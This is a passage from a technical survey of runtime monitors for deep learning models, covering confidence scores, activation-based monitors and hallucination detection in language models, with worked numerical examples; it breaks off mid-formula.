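# Runtime monitoring of deep learning models and its use for the online safety analysis of language models

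## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor observes a trained model in operation and raises an alarm when the model's behaviour may be wrong or unsafe. The idea comes from safety engineering. Neural network researchers first applied it to image classifiers, driving systems and control agents, and since 2024 they have also tried it on large language models, which write their output one small piece at a time.

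Some cars use a neural network to sort every pixel of a camera image into one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes. The list has no class for dogs, so any class the network assigns to the dog is wrong, but the network may still be highly confident. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. For around 4,000 of them, it assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

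More testing before release would not reliably catch this. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write a network's true error rate as a sum over every possible input x:

error rate = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) the right one, the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that x turns up in operation. A test set can estimate this sum only for the O that its makers assumed. If they collected no images of dogs, the estimate leaves dogs out, however many images it covers. Programmers of ordinary software can partly address this problem by measuring coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Researchers have adapted the measure to neurons, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that it tracks the properties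 people care about, because a neuron lacks the clear meaning that a program variable has.

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in some set. One obstacle is the size of the network. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, say that most conventional techniques can handle networks of up to thousands of neurons. At the time, the smallest LLaMA language model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights, of which each neuron has many). More computing power would not remove the other obstacle, which is that the property must be stated precisely, and nobody can define a pedestrian or a dog in terms of pixels. The properties that verifiers can handle tend to be local, for example that small changes to one given picture leave its label unchanged. Such a proof about a picture of an empty road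 does not show that the network will recognize a dog in the road.

Proof and monitoring can also work together. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the proof into operation. For a controller that comes with a neural "certificate" of its safety, a verifier checks only the regions of the state space that the system encounters as it runs. Usually, though, a monitor proves nothing and only assesses whether to rely on the current output, which is a narrower question than a test or a proof addresses. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into the period of use.

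### Written rules and samples of behaviour

For ordinary software, the question often has an exact answer because someone has written down what the program must do. Runtime verification builds monitors from such specifications. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, PyMOP. Python's documentation warns programmers not to check whether a user may open a file and then open it, because an attacker can swap the file in between. PyMOP turns this warning into a finite-state machine, a small table of states and the moves between them. Calling the checking function moves the machine from its start state to a "checked" state. If the program then opens the same file, the machine moves to a state that the specification labels a violation, and code called the handler runs. The monitor keeps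 a separate record for each file, so checking one file and opening another raises no alarm.

Shen and colleagues ran 73 such specifications over the tests of 1,463 projects and found 121 bugs. They reported 93 of them, of which developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. In each case a rule had clearly been broken, but people still had to decide whether it mattered.

A monitor of this kind must also evaluate a run before it finishes. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) uses three verdicts: "satisfied" if every possible continuation would satisfy the rule, "violated" if every continuation would break it, and "unknown" otherwise.

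A program can check its own state against a rule, but a car has no ground truth against which to check its camera system, because finding out whether a pedestrian is in the road is the network's job. Cheng and colleagues list the possible errors (a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class, a wrong size) and point out that a monitor can detect none of them directly. It has to rely on indirect evidence: a second sensor, the laws of motion, consistency from one frame to the next, or signs of trouble inside the network. It also has to be quick. In their example, a perception module handles 10 frames a second. At 108 km/h a car travels three metres between frames, so if a monitor needs several frames to notice a missing pedestrian, the car travels several times that distance first.

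The builder of the monitor has data instead of a rule. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) trace this difference to the component itself, because a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in classical software. Much like the network's builder, the monitor's builder must therefore work from examples. She has inputs on which the network did well, and sometimes a collection of its failures, and must infer from these where the boundary between success and failure lies.

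Rules remain useful wherever another instrument can measure the relevant conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitor a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their first check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of an approach cone, without using the image. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, roll at most 10 degrees either way, and meet four further limits. When they applied the same cone to an existing training set, only 7,868 of its 12,212 images were within the limits.

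Monitors can also check language models against written rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor as a program that computes a property of the sequence of inputs and outputs so far, and states such properties as rules about the order in which events occur. Applying such a rule first requires deciding whether a passage of text counts as an event that the rule mentions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the translation of physical and neural states into symbols is correct.

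### Signal, reference data, threshold, response

Monitors for neural networks use very different mathematics, but nearly all of them have four parts. The signal is the number that the monitor computes at each step. The reference data show what values the signal takes in good cases, or in both good and bad cases. The threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. The response is what the system does after an alarm.

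A second monitor by Dario and colleagues is simple enough to show all four. Its signals are four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. The reference data are the same properties of the training images, to which they fit a statistical distribution. The thresholds cut off the extreme values of each property, for instance the outermost 1%. If an image falls beyond any threshold, the monitor rejects it before it reaches the runway detector.

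Each part can fail in its own way. A dog on a sunny road hardly changes the image's brightness or saturation, so this signal would miss it at any threshold. The thresholds also cause false alarms. If each of the four properties excludes 1% of the training images, the monitor rejects up to 4% of images just like them. For language models, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) takes its signal from a verifier, a separate model that scores the output, and sets one threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples kept aside for the purpose. The paper acknowledges that the monitor inherits the verifier's weaknesses, including its running cost and its vulnerability to deliberate attack.

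Researchers pay the least attention to the response, and Ferreira and colleagues found that the monitors in most studies simply flag a problem. In a vehicle, the natural response is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network, as in the run-time assurance architectures that *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes. But a car often has no simpler way of detecting pedestrians. The fallback is then to hand control to the driver, which is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, or to brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway. Some faults allow milder responses, such as using a backup sensor or software that removes fog from the image.

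A text system can easily stop generating when the monitor raises an alarm. It can also discard the draft and return a refusal, or escalate by passing the case to a human reviewer or to a slower, more careful check. The choice of response should affect the alarm threshold, since a designer can tolerate many more false alarms when an alarm only triggers a second check. Refusals suppress useful answers along with harmful ones, and the measures called safety gain and availability cost quantify this trade-off. Stopping can come too late if the interface displays words as the model produces them, because the reader has already seen everything before the alarm, and Xie and colleagues note that toxic words can do their harm at once.

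### What the monitor can see

One common classification sorts monitors by where they take their signal. An input monitor, like the one for brightness, can reject an image before the network runs. Engineers can build it without knowing the network, but it therefore cannot account for that network's particular weaknesses. A monitor of the internal state reads hidden states, the vectors of neuron values at an inner layer. These contain much information, but Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer to read, and results varied between datasets. An output monitor takes little compute and reads exactly what the rest of the system will use, but the output contains less detail.

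The other classification, which Xie and colleagues use, is based on how much of the model a monitor can access. Black-box monitors have access only to inputs and outputs, grey-box monitors also to the output probabilities, and white-box monitors to hidden states as well. An output monitor can be black-box or grey-box, depending on whether it needs the probabilities. A customer who reaches a language model only through its maker's interface usually has no access to hidden states, and so can't use a white-box monitor. Dario and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for a monitor that can observe anything in the model, including hidden layers, but cannot retrain it. In the classification by access, that monitor is white-box.

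Runtime verification is one of four lines of research behind these monitors. The other three are out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike the training data; misclassification detection, which aims to flag wrong answers, whatever the input; and selective classification, which lets the model decline to answer. Selective classification usually involves training the classifier and the rejection rule together, so changing the rule means retraining the model.

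Detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting wrong answers. If fog covers the road but the network still labels everything correctly, an alarm is correct for an out-of-distribution detector but false for a misclassification detector. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary images, which an out-of-distribution detector has no reason to flag. Ferreira and colleagues cite their own benchmark, in which most out-of-distribution detectors produced many false alarms and many misses when judged by whether the network had actually failed. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for monitors that examine only inputs. They argue that an anomaly in a hidden layer or an output may come from an unusual input or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot tell which. When the aim is safety, it seems better to judge monitors by whether they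 detect the network's failures.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a monitor judges 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are in fact unsafe, with these invented counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe cases | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, here 80/100 or 80%. Papers also call it recall, power or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, here 45/900 or 5%. The chance that a particular alarm is correct, here 80/125 or 64%, also depends on how common unsafe cases are. If only 1 output in 100 were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, 10,000 outputs would produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false.

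Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. To compare signals without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one. For example, if two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe case scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a signal can have a good AUROC but a poor detection rate at the low false alarm rates that a working system needs. Some papers therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, often the 5% used in the table.

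### Text, one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. This process is called autoregressive generation. At each step, the model computes p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}), the probability of the t-th token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these terms. The output generated so far is called the prefix.

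The model's first layer turns each token into a vector. A stack of blocks then reworks the vectors, and each block uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the other tokens available so far. The vectors at any inner layer are called hidden states. At every step, a black-box monitor can read the prompt and the prefix, a grey-box monitor can read the probabilities of the next token, and a white-box monitor can read the hidden states. Each level provides data that the older methods can use, but whether they still work depends on three differences between text generation and image classification.

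The monitor has to judge a language model's output before it is complete. A reply that begins "To open the lock without a key, first" may go on to describe a burglar's technique or to recommend a locksmith. In the three-verdict scheme of runtime verification, the correct verdict for most prefixes is "unknown", so a useful monitor has to estimate how the text will continue. It also needs a unit of text to judge. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) runs in parallel with the language model, treats each passage that ends in a blank line as one step of reasoning, and judges every step together with the original problem and all the steps before it. Each additional judgement is another chance for error. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 steps, and independent errors, about 40% of harmless replies would trigger at least one false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*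 acknowledges that the signal may also drift as the text gets longer, which a constant threshold does not account for.

A language model's answers don't fall into fixed classes. An image classifier's label is either correct or not, but when a language model chooses a token from its vocabulary, there is usually more than one right choice. A low probability may therefore reflect uncertainty about a fact, or only that several wordings would work equally well. It is also unclear what should count as an unfamiliar input for a model whose training text covers a large part of what people write about.

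Finally, calling an output "unsafe" is a judgement about its meaning. Xie and colleagues vary the definition by task, from false statements to toxic language to faulty translation. Truthfulness can be partly checked against public evidence, although they count a refusal to answer as truthful, even if it is unhelpful. They regard toxicity as more subjective because readers differ in what they perceive as aggressive. The labels in the "unsafe" row of a table of counts therefore come from a human rater or another model, and a detection rate of 80% means that the monitor caught 80% of the outputs that rater or model labelled unsafe.

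## Confidence scores, from image classifiers to token probabilities

The cheapest signal for a monitor is one that the network computes anyway. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used that same probability as the monitor's signal:

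s(x) = max_i p_i(x), with an alarm if s(x) < τ

Here τ is the threshold. The method is a grey-box monitor and requires no retraining.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested confidence scores on two tasks. The first was to separate ordinary test images that the classifier had labelled correctly from those it had mislabelled. The AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 0.87 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The second was to distinguish test images from inputs taken from other sources. The AUROC was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes, but only 0.85 for handwritten digits against printed letters.

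The probabilities are misleading if read literally. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and it gave random noise 91%. The scores still separated real digits from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. The method therefore depends on the order of the scores. A designer who reads 0.9 as "90% likely to be right" will probably set the threshold far too low.

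### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs

Softmax has no option for "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability of about 0.987. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead for one class produces a probability close to 1.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. As almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region. The logits then change linearly with α, the gaps between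 them grow without limit, and the largest probability tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear function in a region.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be moved arbitrarily far from the data. It does show that high confidence far from the data comes from the architecture as well as from poor training. As a remedy, Hein and colleagues retrained the network on noise images, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. This lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

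### Temperature and energy

Other researchers left the network alone and changed the score. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divided every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

A large T flattens the probabilities and can also change which inputs look suspicious. At T = 1, the largest probability depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, while at a very large T it depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all logits. For example, logits of (3, 2, −5) score 0.73 at T = 1 and logits of (3, 1, 1) score 0.79, but at T = 10 the first score is higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.38. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes temperature scaling as leaving the ranking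 of inputs unchanged, which is true for two classes but not in general.

Their method, ODIN, also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In one test with CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor missed fell from 34.7% to 4.3% at a false alarm rate of 5%. However, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset, and a designer rarely has samples of the unfamiliar inputs that a monitor will need to catch.

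The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, restores the information about overall size that softmax discards:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is high. With T = 1, the logits (10, 5, 5) have an energy of about −10 and (5, 0, 0) about −5, although their softmax scores are equal. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

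Over six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score cut the average share of missed images from 51% to 33%, again at a 5% false alarm rate. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. So the energy score helped much more at that threshold than across all thresholds.

Neither change removes the problem Hein and colleagues identified. If the gaps between logits grow without limit, they still do so after division by a fixed T. And if the largest logit keeps growing, the energy keeps falling, which makes a very distant input look very familiar.

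### What the large comparisons found

Papers that propose a score usually report that it beats the baseline, but independent comparisons have been less favourable. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images under the same rules. They tuned each method on images from classes that did not appear in the final test. They also excluded some datasets that Liang and colleagues had used, because visible processing artefacts made those images trivial to detect. In the table below, "near" datasets resemble the training images or proved hard to detect, and "far" datasets are easier. ASH is a later method that removes most of the values at a late layer before computing the score.

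| Score (AUROC, near / far) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.88 |
| ODIN | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| ASH | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.96 |

Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN fell below the baseline on CIFAR-10, the dataset of its most striking earlier result, although they used a different network. ASH did very well on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, but poorly on CIFAR-10. They concluded that no method is best in every setting. The newer scores still offer real gains on far datasets, at least with large-scale images.

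These results concern unfamiliar inputs. The case for the newer scores is weaker when the goal is to detect the classifier's actual mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four research communities on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among the answers that the monitor lets through, averaged over all thresholds. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this range, if the baseline includes a version that averages softmax outputs over 50 randomized runs of the network. Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs did best only on new classes, mainly those far from the training data.

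Their measure also resolves a case in which AUROC is misleading. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 than the randomized baseline. But the randomized baseline made the classifier itself more accurate, so fewer errors went undetected in total.

Rounding caused some of the baseline's apparent weakness. When a network is very confident, a computer using the usual 32-bit precision may round the network's largest probability to exactly 1, and the monitor cannot rank answers whose scores tie. For one highly accurate network on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the scores. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95, a larger improvement than those reported for most new methods.

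*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently beat the baseline on medical images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes the baseline as strong and says that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform it at detecting failures.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) traces a limit of all such scores to the classifier's final step, which compresses a long vector of hidden values into one logit per class. ResNet-18, a common network, reduces 512 values to 10 logits on CIFAR-10. Many different hidden states therefore produce identical logits, and no function of the logits can tell them apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that inner layers contain useful extra information. On distorted speech, an added component that used these layers raised the average AUROC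 from 0.80 to 0.97.

### From classes to tokens

At each step a language model is also a classifier, with its vocabulary as the list of classes. Xie and colleagues write its training objective as maximizing Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) over the training text. A monitor can compute two signals from the same probabilities. The first is the surprisal of the token that the model selected:

u_t = −log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

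The second is the entropy of the whole distribution over possible next tokens v:

H_t = −Σ_v p(v | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) · log p(v | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Surprisal is high when the selected token was improbable, and entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. One can be high while the other is low. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the surprisal is 4.6 nats if random sampling selects the second token. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, so a monitor that uses them can only approximate the entropy.

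A reply has many tokens, so the monitor must also combine the values over the prefix. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes length, since every further token makes the product smaller. The usual alternatives are the average, the minimum and the maximum. An invented example shows their weaknesses. Suppose a reply of 20 tokens contains one wrong year, to which the model gave a probability of 0.05, while every other token has a probability of 0.95.

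The average surprisal corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.82. A correct reply gets the same score if every token has a probability of 0.82, perhaps because several wordings were natural throughout. The average also becomes less sensitive as the text grows. After 80 more tokens at 0.95, the typical probability has risen to 0.92, although the text still contains the wrong year. Hendrycks and Gimpel encountered a related problem in speech recognition, where their network predicted a blank symbol with high confidence at most time steps. Ignoring the blank made it easier to separate normal recordings from abnormal ones.

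The minimum token probability, or equivalently the maximum surprisal, picks out the wrong year, but an unusual adjective with a probability of 0.05 would produce the same value in an accurate reply. The minimum never rises as the prefix grows, so with a constant threshold long replies will trigger more false alarms than short ones. It also misses errors spread thinly over many tokens. The maximum token probability is the least useful of these measures, since nearly every reply contains some token that grammar makes almost certain. The maximum token entropy is more sensible, but like the minimum probability it reacts to a single harmless choice of words.

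Averaging over only the most recent tokens is a possible compromise. It keeps the signal responsive in a long text but adds another setting to choose, the number of tokens to average.

### Improbable words and uncertain facts

Every way of combining token probabilities has a more basic limitation. The probabilities measure how a text is likely to continue, which depends only partly on whether the text is true. A token may have a low probability only because several wordings are possible. For example, an answer about the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "The" or "It". A correct surname may also have a low probability because it is rare. A popular misconception can have a very high probability because many people have written it down.

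Autoregressive generation adds a further problem, because a mistake in the prefix also influences later tokens. Once a biography contains the wrong birthplace, every token in a sentence about growing up there may have high probability. A monitor that uses only the probabilities of recent tokens will then fail to flag the sentence, even though it follows from an error.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed the problem of wording by measuring entropy over meanings. Suppose that someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and that it has three possible answers: "1889" with probability 0.5, "It opened in 1889" with 0.3 and "1887" with 0.2. The entropy over wordings is

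−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

That is close to the maximum for three answers, about 1.10, so the model appears to be almost guessing. But the first two answers mean the same. Added together they have a probability of 0.8, and the entropy over the two meanings is

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50 nats

This second quantity is called semantic entropy. The method can't list every possible answer, so it samples several from the model. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning whether one follows from the other. If each follows from the other, the method puts them in the same group. It adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

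Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. They also described a version that works as a black-box monitor because it uses only the share of samples in each group, not token probabilities. The result depends on the entailment check, which can merge answers that differ in an important detail or separate answers that agree.

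SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), is also black-box and applies a similar idea to longer text. The method samples further replies to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the main reply, which the user receives, against all of them. In one version, a language model answers whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. If the main reply says that a scientist was born in Vienna while the samples name five different cities, the sentence scores close to 1. The method relies on the assumption that fabricated claims vary more between samples than facts the model learned in training.

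Both methods are awkward to run during generation. With ten extra samples, the system generates about eleven replies to deliver one, and it must also compare them. It can generate the samples in parallel, but it still has to wait for them before judging even the first sentence. Sampling new continuations from the current prefix at each check would multiply the computation by the number of checks. It would also weaken the test, because every continuation would start from any mistake already in the prefix. One way to avoid the extra computation is to train a probe that estimates semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single reply.

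### Confident errors

All of these signals depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong, which is not the case for some errors. If a model gives the same wrong date in ten samples out of ten, the samples form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. SelfCheckGPT would rate the sentence as fully supported. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

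In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed that ignorance is not the only cause of wrong answers. Across several models and datasets, they found cases in which a model could answer a question correctly, yet gave a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt. These errors are awkward for confidence scores because the correct answer was available to the model, which makes them hard to explain as the result of learning something false.

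Confident errors limit the detection rate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 wrong answers score as high as the model's most confident correct answers. A threshold that catches the other 80 may be usable, but catching the remaining 20 would also flag those correct answers. More samples would give a more precise estimate of the model's uncertainty but would not remove this limit.

It is hard to establish how often confident errors occur, partly because the tests have been unreliable. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined the common practice of labelling an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. Several established detectors performed much worse when a language model judged correctness instead, a method that agrees better with human raters. Simple measures of reply length could rival complicated detectors. As with image classifiers,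 some of the reported advantage of newer scores came from how researchers had tested them.

Attackers can also produce confident errors on purpose. Ferreira and colleagues describe input changes that make a network fail with high confidence, such as painting a road with black lines, which a driving system mistakes for lane markings. They warn that such attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors and call for specific defences. Monitors that rely on confidence are especially vulnerable because these attacks produce errors with high confidence scores.

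## Monitors that compare neuron activations with those seen in training

One family of white-box monitors checks for unusual hidden activations, which may reveal an error even when the network assigns its answer a high probability. To build such a monitor, an engineer runs the training data through the trained network, records the activations at one or more layers near the output, and describes the region they occupy for each class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new input produces activations outside the region for the class that the network predicts. Most versions need only examples that the network classified correctly. The designs differ mainly in how they describe the region.

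### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, kept a single bit per neuron. A neuron counts as on (1) if its value is above zero and as off (0) otherwise, so a layer of four neurons might produce the pattern 1011. They built the monitor in three steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and drop the ones it misclassifies.
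2. For each class, store the patterns that the remaining images produce.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions.

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern is not in the set for the predicted class, so γ acts as the threshold.

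With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored pattern expands into 821 (itself, 40 at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2). To keep the sets manageable, Cheng and colleagues stored them as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of yes-or-no tests on the bits. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, but the diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons. In a wider layer, the monitor tracks only the neurons that most influence the relevant class's score, as measured by the derivative of that score with respect to each neuron.

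They first tested the monitor on a 40-neuron layer of a digit classifier with 98.81% accuracy on MNIST. They reported how often the monitor raised an alarm and what share of the alarms were for misclassified images. The other figures below are calculated from these rates and the network's 119 errors per 10,000 images.

| γ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Alarms on errors | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
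|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasized the last row, where the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and almost a third of its alarms are correct. But at that setting it misses 100 of the 119 errors. At γ = 0 it catches most errors, but about nine in ten of its alarms are false. All the images were ordinary digits, so these figures do not show how the monitor handles unfamiliar objects.

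The second test used GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. The monitor covered only the stop sign and watched 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. At γ = 0 it raised an alarm on 33% of the images, far too many for a network with an error rate of 3.3%. At γ = 3 it raised an alarm on 4.6%, and 54.5% of those alarms were correct. That 54.5% may be only 6 alarms out of 11, because the percentages fit a sample of 240 images. The published numbers do not give a detection rate, because the error rate covers all 43 signs.

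### Boxes

An on-off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 50. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, which for two neurons is a rectangle.

Suppose that three training images of one class produce the activations (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 3). The first neuron ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 2 to 5, so the box is [1, 3] × [2, 5]. A new input at (4, 3) triggers an alarm because its first value exceeds 3. A new input at (1, 5) passes because each value is within its neuron's range, although the two values never occurred together in training. Only the first input triggers an alarm, even though both are at a distance of 1 from the nearest training point.

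The on-off monitor would accept both, since every value is positive. But it can detect some inputs that a box misses. If two neurons were always either both on or both off in training, an input that activates only one of them produces a new pattern, even if each value is well within its range.

The full method of Henzinger and colleagues draws several boxes per class. It collects the activations of the correctly classified training images and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. It increases k until one more group would bring little improvement, then draws the tightest box around each group. An input passes if it falls into any box of the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, the input must pass at each one.

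A box needs only two numbers per neuron, and the check is a series of comparisons. For 10,000 MNIST images, a box monitor on four layers took 2 seconds, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds on one layer. On a layer of 84 neurons, the on-off monitor ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the boxes on unfamiliar objects by training networks on only some of a dataset's classes and then showing them all the classes. The datasets were MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The researchers reported detection and false alarm rates only as bar charts, without exact numbers. A threshold on the softmax probability did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, and monitoring more layers mostly added correct alarms. With five known digits and five unknown ones, enlarging the boxes by about 9% would have removed every false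 alarm, although the researchers derived that figure from the test images.

They also proved that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it, and argued that a false alarm therefore indicates a lack of training data. When they added the test images of the known classes to the monitor's reference data, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, because the monitor had already stored the images it was judging. The larger boxes still often detected almost as many unknown objects as before, which is a more informative result.

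### Distances, and questions to a person

A box gives only a yes or a no. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, kept the groups of activations but measured how far a new point p lies from the centre c of a group:

d(p) = max_i |p_i − c_i| / r_i

Here r_i is half the width of the group's box along neuron i. If a class has several groups, the monitor uses the smallest distance. The box above has half-widths of 1 and 1.5. With its midpoint (2, 3.5) as the centre, the point (4, 3) has a distance of 2 and the point (1, 5) has a distance of 1. An alarm threshold of 1 thus reproduces the box, and a higher threshold enlarges it. They had also tried ordinary Euclidean distance, but it proved unsuitable because some neurons take much larger values than others.

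Each class has its own threshold, which starts at 1 and changes with use. After an alarm, the system asks a person for the correct label and shows her the distance as a measure of the monitor's confidence. If the network was right after all, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of the alarms are correct, the monitor recomputes the centres and raises the threshold d* to

d* + (d − d*) · s*/s

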